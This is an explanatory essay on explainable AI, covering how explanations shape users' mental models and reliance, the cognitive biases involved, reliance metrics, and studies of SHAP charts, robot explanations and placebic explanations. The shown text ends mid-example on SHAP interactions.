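# Explainable AI, users' mental models and the cognitive biases that come between them

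## What explanations of AI are meant to do for users

Explainable AI (XAI) covers the methods and interfaces that give people reasons for an AI system's outputs. If a bank's system recommends refusing a loan, for example, an XAI tool might show the loan officer that the applicant's existing debts counted most against the application. Developers add these explanations because many AI systems are black boxes, which *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) describes as systems with an unintelligible decision-making process.

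In the 1970s and 1980s, AI programs that reasoned with explicit rules, such as the medical system Mycin, could already print the rules behind a conclusion. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the XAI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) describe how deep neural networks made models harder to explain. An analyst can understand a logistic regression model, a formula that combines weighted inputs, and defend it to executives, shareholders and regulators. The analyst cannot do this with a deep neural network, because its output depends on an enormous number of weights that mean nothing individually.

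### The aims

Engineers mostly want explanations for debugging. Explanations for end users are meant to help them understand the system, judge when to rely on its advice, make better decisions, and contest a decision.

Explanations can give users a local or global understanding of an AI system. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as why the system refused a particular loan applicant. A global explanation describes how the system behaves overall, for example that debts matter more than income and age hardly matters. A manager deciding whether to buy the system needs a global explanation, while a loan officer handling one application needs a local one. The officer may never see enough local explanations to work out how the system behaves overall.

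Users need to know when to rely on an AI system because no system is right every time. Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how experimenters measure reliance, follows Schemmer and colleagues in defining appropriate reliance as people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By this demanding standard, a user who accepts everything from a system with 95% accuracy is merely complying, even though they will do well.

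Explanations are meant to help a person and an AI achieve complementary performance, in which the two together do better than either does alone. This requires the person to catch some of the AI's errors without rejecting too many of its correct answers.

The people who want to contest a decision, such as refused applicants, often never use the system. Mueller and colleagues cite four obstacles identified by the computer scientist Ed Felten. The algorithm may be a trade secret, or it may be too complex for a layperson to understand. It may use defensible information and still produce unreasonable or discriminatory decisions. Or people may understand how it works and want to know how that is consistent with law or morality. Mueller and colleagues think XAI could help with complexity. A better chart of input weights seems unlikely to settle whether a decision is just.

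European law covers both oversight and contestation. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, and stay aware that they may tend to rely on it automatically, which the article calls automation bias. Under *Article 86*, anyone who considers that a decision with legal or similarly serious effects has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for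 AI in products that fall under EU safety law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. The amended *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed parts, so the right to an explanation appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, and it is unclear how much use anyone can make of the right before then. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) finds that the Act focuses on providers, the companies that supply the systems, and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias.

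### From explanation to decision

The hope that explanations will improve reliance and decisions rests on an assumed sequence. An explanation improves the user's mental model, the picture of how the system works that the user draws on to predict what it will do. With a better model, the user relies on the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, and so makes better decisions.

The emphasis on mental models owes much to Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who wrote about the design of everyday devices in the 1980s. Norman distinguished the designer's model of a device from the user's model, and pointed out that designers can convey theirs only through the device itself, including its controls, labels and manual. His own refrigerator had one thermostat and a second control that divided the cold air between the freezer and the fresh food compartment, but the controls looked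 like a separate thermostat for each compartment. An owner who believed this would turn one dial, find a day later that both temperatures had changed, and have no idea what to try next. In a 1983 essay, Norman also observed that people's models are incomplete and unstable, and that people keep up rituals they know are unnecessary because these save mental effort.

In XAI, the explanation joins the controls and the manual as a way of conveying the intended model, the understanding of the system that its designers want users to have. The refrigerator analogy is weak here because the developers of a neural network, unlike a refrigerator's designer, don't know in any detail how their system arrives at a given output, although they know how they trained it. The intended model is therefore a simplification that somebody chose, such as "reliable for salaried applicants, less so for the self-employed",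 and the explanation may misrepresent the computation. Raees and Papangelis describe how Morrison and colleagues extended the usual reliance measures to cover cases where a correct prediction comes with an incorrect explanation, or the reverse.

DARPA's XAI programme, which began in 2017, turned the sequence into a research plan. Hoffman, Mueller and others on the programme's psychology team modelled how explanation works. In their account, the user starts with some instruction and a rough mental model, which an explanation then revises. The revised mental model leads to better performance on the task, and to trust and reliance that fit what the system can do. The team assigned a separate measurement to each step. Experts judge the quality of the explanation, users rate their satisfaction with it, a comprehension test assesses the mental model, and the task itself yields a performance score.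 Separating these measurements is the most useful feature of the scheme, because success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. Users can like an explanation that taught them nothing, or learn something true about the system that is irrelevant to the case in front of them.

Mueller and colleagues add two cautions about the sequence. The first is that experimenters should evaluate the person and the machine as one working system, rather than only the AI or only the user. The second is that experimental procedures tacitly leave users to explain the system to themselves. For example, someone who sees a bar chart of input weights still has to work out what it implies, and whether they do so, and how well, depends as much on them as on the chart.

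### Forms of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one prediction. LIME (2016) makes many slightly altered copies of the case and records the AI's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the AI's outputs for similar cases, and the weights serve as the explanation. SHAP (2017) takes the gap between this prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs by a rule from game theory. Suppose the system gives applicants a 70% chance of repaying on average, but gives this applicant 45%. The SHAP values might be −30 points for existing debts, −5 for a short employment history and +10 for income, which add up to the 25-point drop.

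For images, a saliency heatmap does a similar job by colouring the regions that influenced the output most. The paper that introduced LIME gives a well-known example of what such highlighting can expose. It describes a classifier deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which the wolves always stood in snow. The highlighting showed that the snow influenced the classifier's output most.

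Other methods do not use weights. An explanation by similar examples retrieves past cases like the present one, so a dermatologist might see a photograph of a mole beside five earlier moles with known diagnoses. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the system would have recommended approval if the applicant had owed €4,000 less. This is more useful to a refused applicant, who learns what to do next, than to an auditor who wants to know which factors generally influence the system's output. Written reasons explain the output in sentences, such as "The applicant's debts are high relative to income, and the current job began only three months ago." Developers once produced them from templates or from the system's own rules, but large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can answer in ordinary language,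 now write them freely.

These are mostly local explanations, although a developer can average SHAP values over thousands of applicants to get a global ranking of inputs. Good ones explain why the system produced an output, but they do not establish that the output is correct. The loan officer who learns that debts counted for 30 points must still use independent knowledge of lending to judge whether 30 points is reasonable for this applicant. Similarly, a user must know what a wolf is to recognize that the wolf classifier should not rely on snow.

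### Biases on the user's side

The person who makes that judgment does not weigh all information evenly. *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?* (Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues, 2025), a review of 127 papers on human-computer interaction (HCI), traces the notion of cognitive bias to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described how mental shortcuts lead people to judgments that depart systematically from the rational norm. Boonprakong and colleagues count more than 180 documented biases, not all with solid experimental support. Four of them matter most for explanations.

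Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion despite evidence against it. It is one possible cause of over-reliance, a behaviour with which it is easily confused. A user who cannot check the advice may accept a wrong answer without being biased.

Anchoring occurs when early information pulls later judgments toward it. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. Those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, though the wheel had nothing to do with the question. An AI's recommendation can act as an anchor if users see it before they look at the case, and so can the system's first few successes or failures.

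Confirmation bias means giving more weight to information that fits what one already believes. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may take a heatmap over the lower left lung as support, but dismiss the same heatmap as noise if they suspect something else.

People can believe they understand how something works until they are asked to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Their participants rated how well they understood devices such as locks and flush toilets, wrote step-by-step explanations of the mechanisms, and then rated their understanding lower. The illusion is a particular problem for XAI because a tidy chart may well make users feel that they understand a system better when they don't.

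Psychologists disagree about whether to call such tendencies errors. Boonprakong and colleagues contrast Kahneman and Tversky's view with that of Gerd Gigerenzer, who disputes that there is always a rational norm to deviate from and regards shortcuts as a fast and often sensible way to decide with limited time and information. The dispute matters in practice because following a system that is nearly always right, without checking it, may be a reasonable use of a busy person's attention, but an experimenter who looks only at the cases where the system was wrong will record it as bias.

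*How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, a systematic review by Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022), is the most direct attempt to connect the two literatures. From a corpus of 285 papers, it selects 37 that reveal cognitive biases in XAI systems and identifies four ways in which the two interact. Brand (2023) gives examples of each in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

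Biases shape how people design explanations. Users treat explaining as a social exchange, so they prefer interactive tools, and designers would do well to assume this. Biases also distort evaluation. Users' tastes, background knowledge and failure to notice changes on a screen all affect how they rate an explanation, and the ratings can then mislead researchers about whether it works. Explanations can also reduce a bias. The main example is excessive optimism about an algorithm before use, which explanations temper by reminding people not to overestimate the system. But explanations can make biases worse too. Analysing an explanation takes effort that trusting the AI does not, so users misapply explanations or rely on them too much or too little.

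Most experiments on explanations and reliance bear on the last two of these, where the map allows for opposite effects but does not show how likely each is. Bertrand and colleagues catalogued 53 biases from 37 papers. Where a paper did not name a bias, they supplied one from existing taxonomies and general knowledge, so many individual entries probably rest on little evidence. They also suggest that "explanatory heuristics" would often be a better term than biases, which brings their view closer to Gigerenzer's. Three years later, another review, *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* (2025), still started from the complaint that most XAI approaches overlook the complexity of human cognition. It drew 229 full texts from 26,290 records to find out which cognitive processes experimenters study in XAI, and how.

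### Measuring mental models and reliance

Nobody can inspect a mental model directly. The simplest substitute is to ask people how well they understand the system, but the illusion of explanatory depth makes their answers unreliable. Forward simulation is a stricter test, in which the experimenter shows a new case and the person predicts the AI's output. Mueller and colleagues recommend combining prediction tasks with interviews after the experiment. Prediction scores alone can be misleading. If the AI approves 80% of loans, a participant who predicts "approve" every time scores 80% without needing to understand the system. A participant who gives their own answer to each case will also score well if both they and the AI are usually right. The informative cases are those in which the AI errs, and an interview helps show whether the person foresaw the error for the right reason.

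Reliance is behaviour, so it is easier to observe than trust, an attitude that researchers usually measure with questionnaires. Raees and Papangelis insist on separating the two. People can express high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them, or depend on one they distrust because they have no alternative.

When each case has one right answer, two rates describe reliance. The agreement rate is the share of correct AI answers that the user accepts. The error recovery rate is the share of wrong AI answers that the user rejects and replaces with the right one. If p is the AI's accuracy, the accuracy of the user's final decisions follows by arithmetic:

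accuracy = p × agreement rate + (1 − p) × error recovery rate

Take 100 cases and an AI that is right in 80 of them, so that p = 0.8.

| Agreement rate | Error recovery rate | Right decisions in the 80 cases where the AI is right | Right decisions in the 20 cases where the AI is wrong | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| 85% | 60% | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| 95% | 60% | 76 | 12 | 88 |

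The users in the top two rows behave differently but get the same score, which is also the score of someone who accepts every answer without reading it. An experimenter who reported only final accuracy would miss this difference. Users in the second row catch three times as many errors as those in the first, but they also reject twelve correct answers, compared with four in the first row. Only the users in the bottom row score higher than the AI alone, and their result counts as complementary performance if they would have scored below 88 without help.

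The formula also shows that the relative importance of agreement and error recovery depends on p. When the AI is 80% accurate, one percentage point of agreement adds as much to final accuracy as four points of error recovery. At 95% accuracy, it adds as much as nineteen. An explanation that makes users more sceptical of all the AI's advice can therefore improve decisions with a mediocre system but worsen them with an excellent one. With p = 0.6, the rates in the second row give 75 right decisions against 65 for the first; with p = 0.95 the order reverses, at about 84 against 91. Experimenters often choose which cases participants see, and so determine the share of AI errors. A result about final accuracy may therefore not carry over to a system with a different error rate, even if people behave exactly the same.

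Studies only partly agree on these measures. In their review, Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments published since 2018 that measure appropriate reliance objectively, using three different views of what to count. Ten take what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice and counts following wrong advice as over-reliance and not following correct advice as under-reliance. Another ten use the appropriateness view, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, which also considers what the person thought before seeing the advice. Under this view, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was initially wrong switches to the AI's correct answer, and relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who was initially right resists the AI's wrong answer. The remaining two follow Cabitza and colleagues, who ask whether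 the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

The choice of view changes the results. Suppose a user answers wrongly, the AI then gives wrong advice, and the user's final answer is wrong too. On the traditional view this is over-reliance, but the appropriateness view excludes the case because the person and the AI already agreed and the advice may have had no influence. Schemmer and colleagues criticise the older measures because they cannot separate reliance from coincidence. Their remedy requires participants to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as they do in 20 of the 22 studies, but many people at work don't do this. Committing first also makes a person think about the case, which may change how they use the advice.

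Even the terms are easy to confuse. Eight of the studies report an "agreement fraction", the share of all decisions in which the user sides with the AI, whether or not the AI is right. This is different from the agreement rate in the formula above, and a high value could mean that users judge the advice well or that they don't judge it at all. Final accuracy is the most common measure, in 16 studies, followed by over-reliance in 13, while only eight report under-reliance. If researchers count only the wrong advice that users accept, an intervention that makes users reject more advice of every kind will look like a success.

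Raees and Papangelis conclude that there is still limited consensus, and the samples are another reason to be cautious about comparing studies. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. Nearly all of the measures also apply only to tasks with a fixed right answer, where the user either accepts or rejects the advice. A user who asks an LLM for a draft and keeps half of it does neither, and researchers have barely begun to work out what appropriate reliance would mean in that case.

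## People with and without AI training reading the same explanations

The people who build an AI system and the people who use it rarely have the same training, so the same explanation may give them different mental models. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) raised this possibility after a case study in which people familiar with computing differed from others in how understandable they found explanations and how much confidence the explanations gave them. In *The Who in XAI* (2024, first posted in 2021), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues showed the same explanations to people with and without AI training.

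### Three robots that moved alike

Participants imagined being space explorers stuck in a dome on another planet. Their only food was in a distant depot, and a robot had to fetch it across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They could watch but not intervene. Each participant saw six videos of three robots succeeding and failing.

All three robots ran the same program and made the same moves, and differed only in how they explained them. The program used Q-learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. These estimates are called Q-values, and the robot always takes the action with the highest Q-value. One robot gave written reasons for its moves, for example that it had to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only stated its moves, as in "I will move right." The third displayed its current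 Q-values, without labels showing what the numbers were or which action each belonged to.

A translation model trained on human explanations produced the written reasons by generating what a person might have said in the robot's place. They therefore reflected the robot's computation less closely than the numbers, which came directly from it but which hardly anyone could interpret.

The readers were 96 undergraduates on an AI course at an American university and 83 online crowd workers. The students had already sat exams on this type of learning, while the crowd workers reported no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and education. Everyone ranked the robots from first to third, with no ties, on five questions: how understandable the explanations were, how much confidence they inspired, how intelligent and how friendly each robot seemed, and whether it deserved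 a second chance after failing. They also had to justify each ranking in writing. Two of the researchers separately sorted these comments into themes and then agreed on a common scheme.

Both groups ranked the robot that gave written reasons first overall, and many participants wrote that it felt like a companion. But friendliness was the only quality on which the crowd workers clearly preferred it to the robot that gave bare statements. The groups disagreed more about the other two robots, and the table shows which of those two each group ranked higher.

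| Question | AI students | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Statements | Statements |
| Friendliness | Statements | Statements |
| Confidence | No clear preference | Statements |
| Second chance | No clear preference | Statements |
| Intelligence | Numbers | No clear preference |

The students found the numbers harder to understand than the statements, but thought the robot that displayed them was more intelligent. Many took the numbers as proof that the robot used an algorithm, although the other robots used algorithms too. A small minority worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number, and a few guessed roughly what the numbers meant. Others admitted they couldn't follow the logic but trusted it anyway. One said the "under-the-hood math" made the robot more trustworthy.

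Some crowd workers were impressed because they did not understand the output. One wrote that, since it made no sense to them, "I deemed it to be intelligent." Others associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity. The evidence that this group trusted numbers is weaker, however. Its intelligence rankings were spread about evenly over the three robots, so the evidence comes mainly from the comments, and Ehsan and colleagues do not report how many people made them. The students ranked the numbers robot reliably higher than the crowd workers did on confidence, second chance and understandability, but the two groups did not differ reliably in how they ranked it on intelligence.

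Both groups found uses for explanations that the designers had meant only as baselines. Crowd workers used the bare statements to check that the robot did what it had announced. A robot that said it would move right and then did so seemed stable to them, and they read its brevity as confidence. The students wanted to repair things, so they treated the numbers as diagnostic data. One thought they could extract something from the patterns with just pen and paper.

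Q-values cannot support much of this. They show that one action has a higher estimated reward than another, but not how the program reached those estimates, and it keeps no record of that. Still, the students were only partly wrong. Ehsan and colleagues suggest a hybrid display in which a user could expand a written reason to see the Q-values behind it, because debugging requires some view of the mechanism.

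Researchers can't randomly assign people to study AI, so other differences between the students and crowd workers may explain part of the result. The students were also still taking an AI course, and professionals might interpret the explanations better.

### Data scientists and their charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed eleven data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a dataset, a model and a tool for explaining the model. The model used American census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five participants had SHAP charts, and the other six had a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so an analyst can plot and inspect each one.

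The researchers first asked six data scientists what goes wrong in their daily work, then built four of those problems into the data.

| Problem in the data | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Three different names for federal employment | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |

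In total, the participants noticed a problem 11 times out of a possible 44, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. But when the researchers pointed to the weakness by asking whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, ten of the eleven participants saw a problem.

The altered ages produced a spike in the predictions at 38. One participant noticed the spike, could not explain it, and accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it". Another ran a statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test and the chart both used the same corrupted data, so their agreement could not rule out a problem. Others trusted SHAP because it is public and popular, and one of them reasoned that it "must be doing something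 right". Two participants, by contrast, made little use of their tools. One of them lost faith in SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its scores.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis of a local explanation represented, and 1.9% could do so for a global explanation. About half had no correct idea of either. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, but the mechanism people misjudged was the explanation itself.

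The researchers showed about half of the respondents charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had noticed what the charts showed. But they were no less willing to deploy it, and few people in either group voiced any suspicion. About two-thirds of all respondents leaned towards deployment.

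People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. The paper calls the link between experience and scepticism strong, but the correlation between experience and confidence in the explanations was only −0.17, and the researchers had not planned this analysis. The result also fits poorly with the AI students' enthusiasm for numbers. Perhaps a course teaches people to associate numbers with intelligence, and disappointments over years of practice then weaken the association, but neither study followed anyone long enough to test this.

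### Explanations without content

A common mechanism would explain much of this behaviour. Readers who cannot check whether a system reasons well, or do not take the trouble, judge its reasoning by how the explanation looks. They have learned from experience to associate formulas with mathematical skill, for instance, or a polished chart with careful analysis. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that people with different backgrounds make different associations, which would explain why students and crowd workers admired the same numbers for opposite reasons.

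If form alone can do this, an explanation with no content should also raise trust. In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues found a similar effect between people. A researcher asked people at a library copier for permission to go ahead of them. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when told the researcher was in a rush, and 93% agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". With twenty pages, the empty reason no longer increased agreement.

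Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested such explanations in a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the app used the mother's details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and saw how certain each recommendation was.

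| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

These numbers are striking for empty explanations, but the groups are tiny, and Eiband and colleagues describe the results without testing them statistically. Four salads against none would not be a significant difference by the usual standard. The explanations were also not quite empty. In one, users read that they would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". This gives no useful reason, but it does promise a good result, and the group without explanations never saw that promise. Participants who chose the salad may have believed the promise rather than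 responded to the word "since".

In other experiments, explanations did not make people trust or follow an AI more, and sometimes had the opposite effect. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who saw plausible but bogus explanations of an AI's predictions were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised users' reported trust, and they lowered it for a classifier that was 97% accurate. Users distrusted a 3% accurate classifier whatever explanation came with it. With a 76% accurate classifier, they showed the most trust when the explanations were faithful and the most mistrust when the explanations were random.

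These results probably differ because only some of the users could judge the output for themselves. People who have just heard a song have an opinion about it, and people can notice when a classifier is nearly always wrong. The diet app's users could not tell whether the salad would help the mother lose weight. The form of an explanation seems to matter most when users have little else to judge by.

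Eiband and colleagues recommend that experimenters compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation. Without that comparison, a rise in trust is hard to interpret. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of software that suggests which settings to try next, found that rules, pictures and written language all raised users' overall trust scores. Users may have trusted the software more because of the explanations' content, or simply because they were glad to get an explanation.

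### Tone and audience

Wording is also part of an explanation's form, and developers can now change it with an LLM. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) compared neutral explanations with versions in other tones, including formal, authoritative, humorous and romantic. Participants rated how much they wanted to watch a film after reading an AI-written advertisement for it, gave their opinions on controversies such as whether children should have homework, and predicted whether a defendant would reoffend.

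Tone affected people's answers on the controversies whatever their age, gender or personality. In the other two tasks, its effect depended on the reader, and older people were more susceptible overall. These results extend the evidence from impressions to decisions, which Ehsan and colleagues did not measure. Among highly extroverted people, the tones that made a good impression were not reliably the ones that changed decisions. Because the question about homework has no correct answer, a changed opinion on it is not an error. Okoso and colleagues therefore show that tone can influence people, but not that it misleads them.

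Audiences also differ in the content they want. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study that used clinical scenarios, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. This is plausible, since a patient, like a refused loan applicant, may care most about what would have to change, although being satisfied with an explanation does not mean understanding it.

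Knowledge of the subject may protect people from misleading explanations better than knowledge of AI does. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 experiment on diagnosing skin conditions in which fluent explanations of wrong AI advice cut lay people's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students, who had textbook knowledge but little practice, deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. A doctor can check the explanation against the skin in the photograph, whereas the AI students in Ehsan and colleagues' study had nothing similar to check the unlabelled numbers against.

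### Bias or a reasonable guess

Judging by appearances is not always a mistake. If sound systems display some sign more often than unsound ones, the sign is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of sound systems with the sign ÷ share of unsound systems with it)

Suppose 90% of sound models come with charts and only 30% of unsound ones do. Someone who started at even odds should then think a model with charts is three times as likely to be sound as unsound. These shares may once have been roughly right, when charts took skill and effort to make. But SHAP draws equally tidy charts for a good model and for one trained on corrupted ages, so the two shares become nearly equal and the existence of a chart is almost no evidence of whether the model is sound.

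The data scientists' appeal to SHAP's popularity fails for a related reason. Popularity is fair evidence that the software calculates its scores correctly, but not that the model behind the scores is any good. A correct chart of a bad model should make an analyst more worried. These participants also had the data and a tutorial available, so they did not lack better information. Bias seems a fair word for what they did, although some may have put little effort into an exercise with nothing at stake.

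The charge is harder to make against the participants who watched the robots, because Ehsan and colleagues told them to attend to the explanations, made those the only difference between the robots, and did not let them rank two robots as equally intelligent. The participants could therefore only guess from appearances. A few comments went well beyond a guess, such as the students' claims that they could debug the robot with numbers they couldn't interpret.

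Readers who guess because they lack information need more of it, and labeling the Q-values would have been a first step. If readers have the information but ignore it, they need a reason to look at it, and Ehsan and colleagues propose prompts that interrupt quick judgments, along with training examples in which impressive-looking numbers turn out to be faulty or meaningless.

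## Loan decisions with SHAP values: feeling that one understands and understanding

Clearer labels and well-timed prompts help people who have not looked closely at an explanation, but do less for those who have and who stopped once they felt the system made sense. Forward simulation can show whether that feeling is justified.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain them. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a study of memory and this illusion of understanding, describes the experiments in more detail. Participants first learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate their understanding of 48 things. After explaining four of them, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation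 before giving their final ratings. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion is more specific than general overconfidence.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik et al., 2021) summarises four reasons that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for why people overestimate their understanding. People overestimate how well they remember what they have seen, because they keep a mental image that may be wrong. They mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work together. They cannot easily tell when an explanation is complete, whereas they can tell whether they have named a capital city. And most people rarely have to explain a complicated mechanism, so they seldom discover that they can't.

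Later work casts some doubt on this account. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who had tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. Noticing that one doesn't understand zippers should not change how well one thinks one understands snow, so perhaps trying to explain anything makes people more modest about their knowledge in general. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests another cause: people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. An essay, *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026), adds that people may feel they already know whatever a search engine or an AI could quickly tell them.

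Chromik and colleagues expected SHAP values to cause the illusion in two ways. Users who have seen why the system gave a few applicants their scores may remember a rule of thumb that does not hold for others. Users who know that the system considers credit history and education may also feel that they know how it combines them.

### Sixteen loan requests

To test this, the researchers asked people to imagine lending money through an online platform where an AI estimated each borrower's risk of default. The AI was a random forest of 100 decision trees, each trained on a random selection of the inputs, that voted on the outcome. A person can follow one tree but not 100 at once. The forest used seven facts about each borrower, such as credit history and number of dependents, and correctly predicted the outcome of 83% of the loans in a validation set.

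Participants saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk for each. Red cells marked values that raised the prediction above the average of 32%, blue cells marked values that lowered it, and a stronger colour meant a larger SHAP value. For instance, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also sort the table, fetch 16 different requests, or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

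Forty people from a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI. After each stage, they rated their understanding on a scale where 1 meant they could name the inputs, 4 meant they knew the inputs' relative importance, and 7 meant they knew how much each value mattered and how values interacted.

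| Stage just completed | Average rating with a moderator | Average rating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at predictions without explanations | Stage omitted | 4.33 |
| Exploring the table with SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing 50 to 100 words on how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Between exploring the table and seeing the answers, 25 of the 40 moderated participants and 77 of the 107 crowd workers lowered their rating. The average rating fell by 0.87 points in the moderated group and 1.11 points among the crowd workers. Writing an explanation was enough to clearly lower the moderated group's ratings, as in the original experiments. The crowd workers stayed confident until they saw their answers beside the AI's. They had explored the table for only 3.8 minutes, compared with 9.8 minutes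 in the moderated group, so they had less chance to come across awkward cases.

In the six forward simulation questions, participants placed a new borrower's predicted risk in one of five bands, from 0–20% to 81–100%. In the other two prediction questions, they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the crowd workers 2.66, while guessing would give 1.86. Both groups had learned something about the forest, but much less than a rating above 4 implies, since such a rating meant knowing at least which inputs mattered most.

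The experiment shows that people overrated their understanding, but not that SHAP values were the main reason. The crowd workers already rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only the predictions, and the explanations raised this by only 0.42. Chromik and colleagues did not test anyone before they saw the explanations, so it is unclear whether actual understanding rose by more or less than perceived understanding. Some of the final drop in ratings may also reflect disappointment at a low score. 85% of the moderated participants and 69% of the crowd workers agreed that the procedure helped them judge their own understanding, and the researchers suggest that designers include a similar procedure when users first learn a system.

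### How people generalised, and why it failed

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud while they explored. They began with the colours, scanning down a column for what one of them called "global heuristics that always apply". Another sorted the table, quickly fetched new requests, and soon decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, but a few requests later he found a borrower who contradicted this.

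Such outliers guided most of the analysis. Participants copied an odd case into the simulator and changed one value at a time, or compared two borrowers who differed in only a few respects. All six realised that the inputs interacted, but often misjudged how much. They remembered surprising cases as short anecdotes, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another input, such as gender, had contributed. Some assumed that an effect must keep growing in the same direction, so two dependents should matter more than one, and called the AI illogical when the effect did not grow.

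These were sensible ways to investigate, but SHAP values make interactions hard to see. To calculate them, imagine revealing an applicant's details one at a time. With nothing revealed, the prediction is the average over all applicants. Each new detail moves it to the average over applicants who share the details revealed so far, and that detail gets the credit for the move. The size of the move depends on the order, so the SHAP value is the mean over all possible orders:

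SHAP value of a detail = average over all orders of (prediction with the detail − prediction just before it)

Suppose an AI predicts a default risk of 0.7 if income is low and debt is high, and 0.1 otherwise. Half of applicants have a low income and half have high debt, independently of each other. A quarter therefore have both, and the average prediction is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25.

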